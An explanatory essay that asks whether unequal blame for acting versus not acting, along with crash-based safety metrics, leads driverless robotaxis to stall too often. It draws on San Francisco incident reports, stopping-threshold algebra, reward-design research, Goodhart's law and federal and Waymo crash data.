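# Whether unequal blame for acting and not acting makes driverless cars stop too often

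## Why a stopped driverless car can do harm

A robotaxi is a driverless car that paying passengers hail through a phone app. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026, and each week they drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

Driverless cars sometimes stall, meaning that they stop where and when they should be moving, such as in a traffic lane, in an intersection or on a light rail track. One explanation is that developers have too little reason to prevent stalls, because crashes lead to lawsuits and headlines and count in the safety statistics, while blocked streets mostly do not. Another is that the software fails to find a way forward.

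### How the cars drive, and what remote help does

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving. Cameras, radar and laser sensors feed software that, many times a second, places the car on a detailed map, identifies other road users, predicts where they will go and picks a path. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system works only under set conditions (certain streets, speeds or weather) and must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help. Robotaxi companies aim for level 4.

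Remote staff can advise a driverless car, but they do not steer it. SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice from a distant human that lets a trip continue when the system meets a situation it cannot manage. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives a typical case in which traffic cones stand in an odd pattern at a construction site, and the system sends an agent a question about which lane they close. The agent sees live feeds from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the sensors have detected. The agent can then mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software checks the advice against its own readings and may reject it.

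Nobody watches the cars continuously. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, one for roughly every 43 cars. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that some of them worked in the Philippines. So few assistants can be enough only while few cars need help at once.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' January draft rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), distinguish remote drivers, who brake, steer or accelerate a car in real time, from remote assistants, who do not.

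Waymo acknowledges that a car may stop even after an agent has advised it. The car sometimes starts again by itself, but if it doesn't, a member of the company's roadside team has to retrieve it manually. How long that takes depends on how fast the person can reach the car.

### The minimal risk condition

Just as a human driver who feels ill pulls over, an automated driving system that cannot continue should bring the car to a low-risk state, usually a stop. Engineers call this state the minimal risk condition. SAE International defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. In the standard's example, a driverless city car with a fault switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

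Regulators want such a state because a level 4 car has nobody to hand over to, so without one, a fault could leave a moving vehicle with nothing in control of it. California's April 2026 rules require manufacturers to describe how their system achieves a minimal risk condition, and how the car will come to a controlled stop if the system cannot achieve one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

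The definition doesn't specify where the car stops. The car may leave the traffic lanes, return to its depot or halt in its current path. Sometimes halting in its path is the best option available. For example, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2022), a car whose driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, so it should stop in the lane with its flashers on and call for help.

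A working car that pauses in a live lane where a human would have kept going is harder to classify. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says a system that does this while waiting for remote assistance arguably belongs at level 3. For four years he has pressed for a minimum standard in the SAE definition, so that not every halt would qualify. The definition also mentions only the risk of a crash, and not other harms such as delay to a bus behind the car.

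For most kinds of doubt, though, stopping is a good response. A stationary car adds no kinetic energy to a collision, and a slow one adds little, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A car at 5 mph has a twenty-fifth of the energy it has at 25 mph. Waiting also gives the car time to see whether the pedestrian behind the van steps out, and gives the remote agent time to reply. A car can undo a needless stop in seconds, but not a collision. Careful human drivers slow down in fog for the same reasons.

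This reasoning is strongest for short stops where others can get past, and it weakens as the stop lengthens and the queue grows.

### What San Francisco reported in 2022 and 2023

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves robotaxis for the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry paying passengers. In June 2022 the Commission allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that lost its driverless permits in 2023, to charge for rides in 30 cars between 10 pm and 6 am. That December Cruise asked to serve all of San Francisco at all hours, starting with 100 cars, and Waymo filed a similar request. The city protested both requests.

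From late May 2022, San Francisco's emergency managers noticed 9-1-1 callers complaining about driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes. *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), which the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) filed jointly with two other city bodies, lists 92 incidents between May 29 and December 31, 2022. Some lasted minutes, long enough for the lights to change several times, and others lasted hours. In 15 percent of the reported incidents, several Cruise cars stopped together. About 88 percent happened on streets with bus or rail service, and 70 percent on the 12 percent of streets where more than two thirds of the city's severe and fatal injury crashes occur. These street percentages may partly reflect where the cars drove and where people were around to complain, but Cruise had redacted the mileage and location data needed to check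 this.

Transit riders bore much of the documented delay. Shortly after 9 pm on September 23, 2022, five Cruise cars stopped on Mission Street, two in the bus lane, two in the lane beside it and one across the center line. A bus with 45 riders could not get around them and waited at least 13 minutes. The night before, a stall of about 21 minutes on O'Farrell Street had delayed a bus with 19 riders. That bus then returned to the yard, so people farther along the route had to wait too. A week later, a Cruise car narrowly missed a light rail train at Carl and Cole streets and blocked both tracks for about 7 minutes, affecting 140 riders. SFMTA argued that a human driver who made the same mistake would probably have backed up and let the train pass.

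When a transit vehicle is stuck, the delay reaches people at later stops, then upsets the spacing of the vehicles behind it. In a case study of the Market Street subway, one 15-minute delay could cause two and a half hours of residual congestion. SFMTA projected that a stall like the one on Mission Street could affect roughly 6,000 riders at peak hours, and one like that on O'Farrell Street about 3,000. Both numbers are about a tenth of daily ridership on the affected lines, so they look like rule-of-thumb estimates of how many people travel at that hour. They do not measure how long those people would wait.

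A stalled driverless car can also cause a crash without being hit. Callers told the city that drivers had driven on the sidewalk to get around one, and SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023) warns of abrupt lane changes, hard braking and swerves into bike lanes. On March 10, 2023, two private cars collided near Shrader and Oak streets as their drivers tried to pass a disabled Cruise car, according to SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), which the city filed in May against the Commission's plan to approve Cruise's request.

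A stopped car can also delay fire crews, which is more serious than delaying a bus. On April 5, 2022, a stopped Cruise car obstructed a Fire Department vehicle on its way to a three-alarm fire. By May 2023 Fire Department staff had written 18 reports of driverless cars interfering with emergency operations, most of them about Cruise. Not all the complaints were about stopped cars. In January 2023 a Cruise car drove into a fire scene on Hayes Street and kept moving, and firefighters had to break its front window to keep it off their hoses.

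The city's monthly totals also combine stalls with erratic driving and intrusions into construction zones. Reports about Cruise and Waymo together rose from 24 in January 2023 to 87 in April, but Waymo was expanding its driverless operations at the time. Few of the 2022 reports had involved Waymo, whose cars may have driven better or may just have driven less. SFMTA thought the reports captured a small minority of incidents. Nobody could test that belief because no California regulator then required companies to report unplanned stops, as SFMTA's *Joint Post Workshop Comments* (2023) pointed out that June. The record is good evidence that stalls do harm and of how they do it, but poor evidence of how often they do.

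Cruise held that these stops were an appropriate and safe response. SFMTA replied that stopping to avoid an imminent crash does not show that a car performs safely if its own driving created the danger. Both could be right about the incident at Carl and Cole, where stopping may have been the best option left after the car had made a bad move.

### The claim and its rival

Omission bias helps explain why stalls might persist even if developers could reduce them. It is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. For example, most people think worse of a tennis player who recommends a dish to a rival who is allergic to it than of one who hears the rival order it and keeps quiet, though the rival falls ill either way. Researchers disagree about whether this tendency is a mistake or a sensible way to assign responsibility.

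Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A call center that pays its staff for short calls will get short calls, including some that end before anyone has solved the customer's problem.

A driverless car stops when the estimated probability of a crash exceeds its stopping threshold. The claim at issue is that unequal blame for acting and not acting leads developers to set this threshold too low, so their cars stop too readily. Unequal blame could influence developers in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

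Liability is one source of this unequal blame. A pedestrian hit by a car has an injury, a medical bill and a company to sue. The 45 riders on Mission Street lost nearly ten hours in total, but only about 13 minutes each, so probably none of them would hire a lawyer.

Crash-based safety measures, such as injury crashes per million miles, could also encourage companies to build cars that stop too often, because they count only collisions. A stalled car doesn't affect them unless something hits it. If regulators and companies treat these measures as the target, Goodhart's law implies that cars will score well and still block streets.

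Companies also face blame from the public and officials, which omission bias would skew. According to this explanation, people condemn a company far more when its car hits someone than when its car delays an ambulance, even if the delay does as much harm, and the company adjusts its software accordingly.

The rival explanation is that the cars stop because their software cannot work out what to do, and that they would stop just as often if every delayed bus rider could sue. After a power outage in December 2025 left Waymo cars standing in San Francisco's streets, Smith speculated about causes of this sort, none of which requires anyone to have preferred a stall to a crash. The outage might have cut the cars off from remote assistance, the software might have rejected everything the assistants suggested, or requests might have piled up faster than the company could sort them.

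A regulator would act differently depending on which explanation holds. If penalties set the stopping threshold, new penalties should change it. If cars stop because the software can't find a usable path, a fine for stalling punishes a company for a limitation it may not be able to fix soon, and might tempt it to let its cars proceed without a reliable path. But the explanations overlap, because a company decides how many remote assistants to employ and how much engineering time to spend on handling traffic signals that have lost power, and it may spend less on both if stalls cost it little.

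## Working out how unequal penalties change when a car stops

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a delivery van that half blocks its lane. It can edge around the van, with a small chance of hitting someone, or stop and hold up everyone behind. We can use a little algebra to work out how much unequal blame could shift this choice.

### The stopping threshold

Let p be the chance of a crash if the car proceeds, C the harm the crash would do, and S the harm from inaction if the car stops instead. Both harms need a common unit, here dollars, though putting a price on S is hard. Proceeding does an expected harm of p × C and stopping does a harm of S, so for society as a whole the car should proceed when

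p × C < S, or equivalently p < S/C.

The stopping threshold that minimizes total harm is therefore S/C. If a crash does $200,000 of harm and a stall does $200, the threshold is 200/200,000, or 1 in 1,000.

The developer doesn't bear all of either harm. If it bears a share a of crash harm and a share b of stopping harm, proceeding is cheaper for the developer when

p × aC < bS, or equivalently p < bS/(aC).

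If the developer pays for crashes in full (a = 1) but for only a twentieth of the harm from stalls (b = 0.05), a stall costs it $10, a crash still costs it $200,000, and its threshold falls to 1 in 20,000. The car is then twenty times as cautious as it should be. Suppose the chance of a crash in passing the van is 1 in 5,000. Proceeding does an expected $40 of harm and stopping does $200, so society is $160 better off if the car goes. The car stops anyway, because the developer expects to pay $40 if it goes and only $10 if it stops.

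The threshold depends on a and b only through the ratio of b to a. A developer that bore 5 percent of both harms would choose the same threshold as society, and one that bore the full cost of stalls but little of the cost of crashes would have cars that stopped too rarely. The share a can also be greater than 1. A company that loses its permits after a crash may lose far more than the victim did, and at a = 2 the threshold in the example drops to 1 in 40,000. Who legally bears which costs is a separate question.

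Making the threshold twenty times lower adds stalls only in situations where p lies between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the number of stalls need not rise twentyfold. Nobody outside the companies knows how common those situations are. A robotics experiment shows that unequal penalties can cause many false alarms. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) describes software that predicts when a simulated robot is about to fail and that penalizes a missed collision more than a false alarm. With fixed weights on the errors, it caught 96.6 percent of the collision samples and had a false alarm rate of 41 percent. With adaptive weights, it caught 98.4 percent, but the false alarm rate rose to 80 percent.

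### When stopping itself causes crashes

Stopping can also cause a crash, because other drivers may hit the stalled car or crash while getting around it. The calculation so far has left out this risk. Let q be the chance that stopping causes a crash, and assume that this crash would be as bad as the one the car is trying to avoid. The expected harm from stopping is then S + qC, and society's threshold rises to S/C + q. If q is 1 in 2,000, the expected harm from stopping is $300, and the car should proceed at any risk below about 1 in 670. If p is smaller than q, stopping is a mistake even when it delays nobody.

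The effect on the developer depends on who pays for those crashes. If the developer pays for them in full, a stop costs it $110, of which $10 is for the delay and $100 is for the crash risk. Its threshold for stopping is then about 1 in 1,800, and it is less than three times too cautious. But if the crash is between two other vehicles, like the pair that collided near Shrader and Oak streets while passing a disabled Cruise car, the developer may pay no larger a share of the crash than of the delay. If it pays 5 percent of both, a stop costs it $15 and it is again twenty times too cautious.

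### Why much stopping is still right

Because C is so much larger than S, a car should often stop even when proceeding would probably be safe. At a risk of 1 in 500, proceeding does an expected $400 of harm and stopping does $200, so the car should stop. In 499 of 500 such cases, though, there would have been no crash, and the stop would look needless to an onlooker. Videos of such stops, even in large numbers, are therefore weak evidence that the threshold is too low. If the possible crash would kill someone, C might be $10 million, and a stop that does $200 of harm would be justified at any risk above 1 in 50,000.

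The car can also pause and ask a remote assistant for help. Medicine has a well-known version of this problem. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Treatment is best above the higher threshold, no treatment is best below the lower one, and testing is best between them. Asking the assistant is the car's equivalent of testing. Suppose the risk is again 1 in 500 and a short pause does $5 of harm. Nine times in ten, the assistant finds the way clear and the car proceeds without risk. The tenth time, the risk turns out to be 1 in 50 and the car stays put, which does $200 of harm. Asking then does $25 of harm on average, far less than either going or stopping without advice, provided the assistant answers quickly.

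The value of b isn't zero either, because a stall loses the company a fare and some goodwill, and sometimes requires a manual retrieval. If b were zero and the developer earned nothing from driving, its best threshold would be zero and the cars would never leave the depot. Participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found robotaxis overly cautious, and one recalled seeing a car stand still for more than 30 minutes. If retrieval and the lost fare came to $80 of the $200 cost, b would be 0.4 and the developer would be only two and a half times too cautious.

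Waymo has moved its cars the other way. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company set out to make them "confidently assertive", which one of its product directors called necessary for expanding in San Francisco. Waymos now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. One frequent rider had avoided taking them downtown after once sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but began taking them there after the change.

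These commercial costs don't rise with the harm to other people, though. When five Cruise cars held up a bus with 45 riders on Mission Street, the company's own losses would have been about the same if the bus had been empty. A threshold based on those losses would stay the same as the queue behind the car grew, while the right threshold would rise. The gap between the two should be widest for stalls on crowded streets that end without a retrieval, because they cost the company almost nothing.

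### From penalties to software

One way to build driving software is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and learns to maximize a score set by a reward function. Engineers do not enter the threshold bS/(aC) directly, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same threshold logic to check published reward functions. It compares three trips: one that arrives, one that crashes halfway, and one where the car never leaves its parking space. It then calculates the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score equally well.

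Nine of the functions gave enough detail for the calculation. Seven scored the crash higher than staying parked, and none of the nine required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. These research functions would therefore lead a car to take far too much risk, though one was for a racing game and none came from a robotaxi company. All eight research teams that described how they designed their function had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, so its numbers didn't reflect a considered judgment of how bad a crash is.

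Knox and colleagues also discuss the opposite failure. A large crash penalty can leave a learning system stuck in place, because it still drives so badly that moving isn't worth the risk. The same penalty would do little to slow a skilled driver, whose p is lower in every situation. So a stall can result from a low threshold, poor driving, or a wrong estimate of p. A car that estimates the risk of passing the van at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000 will stop under either of the thresholds in the example. In the model, this is the rival explanation for stalls, and changing a or b would not correct the estimate.

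*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) gives some support for the basic direction of the effect. In its economic model, cars drove more attentively when their manufacturer gave crash losses more weight relative to production costs, and less attentively when it gave them less. But the manufacturer in that model is idealized. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports an experiment on steering past pillars. Raising the collision penalty to 25 and then 50 times its original size widened the gap to the pillars only partially and unreliably over ten training runs at each level. So even if a developer feared crashes fifty times as much, its car might not drive as if it did.

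### Where the engineering effort goes

The threshold concerns a single decision on the road, but penalties also affect what a company works on in the years before. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic account of this effect. Its leading example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so critics of such pay expect teachers to shift time from the untested parts of the job to the tested ones.

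In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. Suppose the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all. The best reward for a unit of the measured work is then

B₁ − k × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is $10, B₂ is $8 and k is 0.5, the employer should pay $6, not $10. At k = 1.5 the best reward is below zero, even though the measured work is useful.

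Avoiding crashes is the measured task for a robotaxi developer. If regulators and the public look only at crashes, the developer will tend to underfund work that mainly shortens stalls, such as remote assistance. Stalls will then be longer and more frequent, even if the stopping threshold is exactly right.

However, k can be negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. Software that recognizes a half-blocked lane more reliably should have fewer crashes and fewer stalls. Rewarding crash avoidance would then reduce stalls too. Whether crash penalties lead to more stalls therefore depends on whether the developer prevents crashes by improving the car's perception or by making it stop sooner.

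Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay, much as robotaxi companies fix some stalls for their own reasons. If the unmeasured task cannot be measured, the employer can encourage it only by weakening the reward for the measured one or by restricting what else the worker may do. Few regulators would want to soften the penalties for crashes, but they may not need to, because stalls, unlike higher-order thinking, are fairly easy to measure.

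### Which version of Goodhart's law would fit

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper distinguishes four variants, only some of which could make a car stop.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a good score also selects for luck. The company with the lowest crash rate out of ten is probably both careful and lucky, so its record will make it look safer than it is, but this won't make its cars stall more. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. A regulator that confined robotaxis to quiet streets would see fewer crashes without any improvement in the software. This doesn't explain stalls either.

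Extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but fails outside it, is more promising. Among human drivers, a low crash rate is a fair sign of good driving, since hardly anyone avoids crashes by stopping in moving traffic. A fleet that stopped whenever it was uncertain would be outside that range, as would one that avoided every crash by never leaving the depot, so a low crash rate would not be a good sign that either fleet drove well.

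The adversarial variant involves another party with its own goals. It includes cobra effects, named after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In an ordinary cobra effect, the regulator offers a reward and the recipient changes a factor the regulator had ignored because it never used to vary. A car's readiness to stop is such a factor, because a developer can set it for a whole fleet at once. This variant fits best if a company lowered its cars' threshold for stopping to protect its crash record.

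However, this can happen without anyone intending it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe another form in which the recipient only selects for the proxy. A company that tested ten versions of its software and released the one with the fewest crashes per million miles would tend to pick a hesitant one, and its internal emails would contain no discussion of accepting more stalls to reduce crashes.

How much this matters depends on what happens to total harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing a measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the gap is occasionally very large. Stalls may well fit that pattern, since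 most delay a few people by a few minutes but an occasional one blocks a fire engine.

### What evidence would settle it

Proving a Goodhart effect requires evidence that links the stalls to the published safety statistic. A stopping threshold that is too low isn't enough, because lawsuits could lower the threshold even if nobody published a statistic.

| Evidence to collect | Points to a Goodhart effect | Points away from it |
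|---|---|---|
| Crashes and stalls per mile for successive software versions on the same streets | Crashes fall while stalls rise, and total harm stops falling | Both fall together |
| The car's own estimate of p at each stall | Many estimates are well below S/C | Most are above S/C, so the stop was right or the estimate was wrong |
| The company's criteria for releasing software | Only crashes can block a release | Stalls can block one too |
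| Stalls before and after a regulator starts publishing them | A quick fall from changed settings alone | No fall until the software can handle more situations |

The second row distinguishes a low threshold from bad estimates, but only the company has the data. The last row is less conclusive than it looks, because a company could also respond to publication by hiring more remote assistants. That would suggest that incentives matter, but it wouldn't show that the threshold had been too low.

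Waymo's shift toward assertive driving is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, which assumes that a developer cares only about crash figures. The shift is consistent with a developer also wanting to attract riders. It provides little evidence about stalls that riders hardly notice or that happen when a whole fleet can't determine how to proceed at once.

Excessive caution also doesn't prove a commercial motive. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a vehicle partly blocking its lane. Autoware stopped in 168 of 252 runs, almost always at a distance the assessment classed as ultra-conservative, and drove past without contact in the other 84. Whether it stopped depended mostly on the other vehicle's sideways position, and repeats of the same layout always ended the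 same way. That looks more like a fixed rule about clearance than a weighing of harms.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that the incidents at one of the sites, on Highway 101, had involved no injuries or collisions. The company has been penalized heavily for moving when it should have stopped, even without a crash. The ban therefore allows a test of whether penalties determine how readily a car stops. If they do, Waymo's cars should now stall more often near roadworks on ordinary streets. Comparing those stalls with stalls elsewhere in the same weeks would help to separate the effect of the ban from the effect of freeway traffic moving onto those streets.

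## Checking what crash-based safety figures leave out

A count of crashes would leave out the bus delay on Mission Street and the construction-zone incidents on Highway 101, because no vehicle hit anything. Whether it would include a stall that leads to a collision depends on who compiles the count.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes two stalls by Waymo cars that show how much the outcome of a stall depends on luck. On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane about 30 meters past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles got around it. Then a Honda SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. Neither touched the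 Waymo, but the truck swerved, crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to the hospital.

In March 2026 another Waymo reached the edge of its service area in Miami, braked hard and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp, according to its rider. Cars swerved around it for 45 minutes until a tow truck came. Nobody collided, although the car blocked the ramp for about twenty times as long as the first car had stood on US 101 before the crash there.

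### The federal crash reports

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies, under its Standing General Order, to report crashes in which an automated driving system was driving at impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes without an impact therefore falls outside the definition, even if it holds up a fire engine.

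The company's own car counts as involved, even if it touches nothing, when its steering, braking or other performance contributed to an impact between others, or when someone alleges that it did. A crash like the one on US 101 is therefore reportable.

Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs a tow, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They report lesser crashes monthly if the expected damage exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they report only crashes in which the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

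The $1,000 limit took effect on June 16, 2025. If a driver squeezing past a stalled robotaxi scrapes it and does $600 of damage, the company no longer has to report it. NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026) that it had designed the limits to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car, and that reports of minor damage had seldom helped its investigations. That is a reasonable choice for an agency looking for defects, but repeated scrapes against cars stopped in awkward places are one of the few signs of stalls in crash data. A fall in such reports after June 2025 is therefore not evidence that the cars stop less.

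NHTSA kept the order unchanged after considering 14 comments. The agency declined to require reports of near misses, which it thought would burden companies too much. It also declined to collect total mileage. It recognized that an automated car can contribute to a crash while stationary, but it expects to learn of the worst cases from the remaining reports, complaints and the news. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

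The agency can also act on problems that the order doesn't cover. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that a week later he described plans for rules on how driverless cars behave, with tests to measure that behavior.

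The same article mentions Waymos that drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses. Crash counts miss these errors too when nobody gets hit, so they leave out more than unnecessary stops. But a car that keeps passing stopped school buses will eventually hit a child and make the crash figures worse, while a car can keep delaying buses for years without affecting the figures.

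### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles collected yearly disengagement reports from companies testing automated cars until it rewrote its rules in April 2026. A disengagement was a switch out of automated mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over at once. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

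Companies could improve this figure in several ways without making the software better. They decided for themselves which takeovers had been necessary for safety. They could test on easy roads in California and do the difficult driving in another state. They could also tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would have made the tests more dangerous. Goodhart's law applies here because the ranking gave companies a reason to do all of this.

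A car that blocked a lane for ten minutes would rarely have appeared in the reports. A test driver would normally take over long before then, and the company could leave the takeover out if it decided that safety hadn't required it. The reports also left out cars in commercial service under a deployment permit, which are the most likely to stall with nobody at the wheel.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

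Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers in the same cities. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury than the human average and 95 percent fewer causing a serious injury or death. Waymo takes its own crashes from federal reports and human drivers' crashes from police records. It adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for injury crashes not reported to the police.

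A blocked lane without a collision can't appear in this comparison. The US 101 crash can't appear either, because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. Police records don't list untouched vehicles, so counting them for Waymo alone would make its record look worse than that of a human who did the same thing. The rule is fair if robotaxis and human drivers are about equally likely to cause crashes between other road users, but it hides a real difference if robotaxis stop in live lanes more often.

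The results by crash type are also relevant to stopping. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the human ones.

Waymo's figures don't separate crashes in which its car ran into another vehicle from those in which another vehicle ran into its car. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did so for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. They read the narrative in each federal report from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human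 drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. The 40 percent estimate is based on 13 crashes, and the true figure could be anywhere from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often.

Even an ideal robotaxi would improve least on crashes in which it is hit from behind, because a car waiting at a red light can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. The smaller gain therefore need not mean that Waymos brake too readily and surprise the drivers behind them. The best estimate is still below the human rate, so there is no evidence here that Waymo's stops cause more rear-end crashes than ordinary human driving does.

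Injury figures also make a driverless fleet look safer than its driving alone would, because empty cars have no occupants to hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 had nobody inside. Empty cars don't explain most of the gap, though, since crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle were also 82 percent rarer for Waymo.

### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using liability claims instead of crash reports. The comparison covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared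 with people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic emergency braking.

A ten-minute blocked lane wouldn't appear in these figures, because delay alone is neither property damage nor bodily injury. The US 101 crash might appear, because the truck's owner could file a claim against Waymo even though nothing touched the Waymo. Claims are therefore better than Waymo's own comparison at detecting this kind of stall, but only if someone thinks to blame the stopped car and expects the claim to succeed.

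### The 78 serious crashes

Understanding AI read Waymo's federal reports from August 15, 2025 to March 16, 2026 and examined the 78 crashes that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or inflated an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period.

| What happened | Crashes | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 | 24 while it waited at a stop sign or light, 13 while it was moving, 6 while it yielded, 4 after it stopped for a passenger, 1 in a line of stopped cars |
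| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 | Includes 2 during a pickup or drop-off, 2 sideswipes on narrow streets and 1 apparently deliberate |
| Someone hit a moving Waymo | 12 | 4 vehicles crossed into its lane, 3 turned left in its path, 3 cars or bicycles hit its side at an intersection, 2 vehicles hit it after colliding with others |
| Nothing touched the Waymo | 2 | The US 101 crash, and a rear-end crash two vehicles behind a Waymo |
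| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 | Scottsdale, Palo Alto, Phoenix and Santa Monica |

A Waymo in Santa Monica braked from 17 to 6 mph before hitting a child near an elementary school at drop-off time. The review could not establish whether the car should have been going more slowly before it braked. It describes this as the only case in which a moving Waymo hit someone or something and might plausibly have been at fault.

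In all the other possible errors, the car was too cautious and stopped in the wrong place or stayed there too long. In Palo Alto a Waymo stopped in a crosswalk while turning right, and a cyclist riding against a red light hit its side. The cyclist might have passed safely if the car had kept going. In Phoenix a Waymo braked for a dog and another vehicle hit it from behind. In Scottsdale a Waymo stayed on a teenager's foot. At least one Waymo was standing in a "no stopping" zone when another vehicle hit it. Two more may have braked for nothing before a driver ran into them. Waymo said one of these braked because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle.

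Including the US 101 crash, about seven of the 78 crashes may have involved errors of caution. Far more involved a stopped Waymo, but in 24 of those it was properly waiting at a sign or a light.

We would expect this if the claim about unequal blame were right, since a car with a very low threshold for stopping would rarely hit anything and would sometimes stop where it shouldn't. The rival explanation fits some of the cases at least as well. The car on US 101 was there because of a routing error and had no shoulder to pull onto when it stopped. The car in Miami had reached the edge of the area where it could drive. There is no sign in either case that the software compared the risk of a crash with the harm of a stall and gave the crash too much weight.

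The 78 cases also can't show how common stalls are, because a stall enters this sample only if another driver then makes a mistake. Four drivers had passed the car on US 101 without making a mistake.

### How fault coding treats a stopped car

When one vehicle runs into another from behind, police and researchers usually classify the rear vehicle as striking and the front one as struck. This is normally a good guide to who drove badly. But if a robotaxi brakes for an emergency vehicle that isn't there and the driver behind hits it, the robotaxi is still classified as struck. This classification doesn't settle whether the robotaxi's company is legally responsible.

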